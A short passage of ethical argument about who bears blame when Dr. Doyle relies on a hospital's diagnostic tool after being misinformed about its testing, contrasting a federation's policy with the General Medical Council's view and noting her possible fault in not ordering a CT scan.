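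Dr. Doyle asked the right question and got a false answer. Payne's reading of the federation's policy would still put the onus on her. This might be defensible as a way to give the patient someone to hold accountable, but it isn't a good reason to blame her. Blaming her would also give hospitals less reason to be open, since the doctor would take part of the blame for their secrecy. The General Medical Council's division of responsibility is better here, because the people who tested the tool remain responsible for the testing.

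Even Dr. Doyle could still be to blame for not ordering a CT scan. If the woman had been coughing up blood for a month, that was a reason to order one, however good the hospital claimed the tool was.
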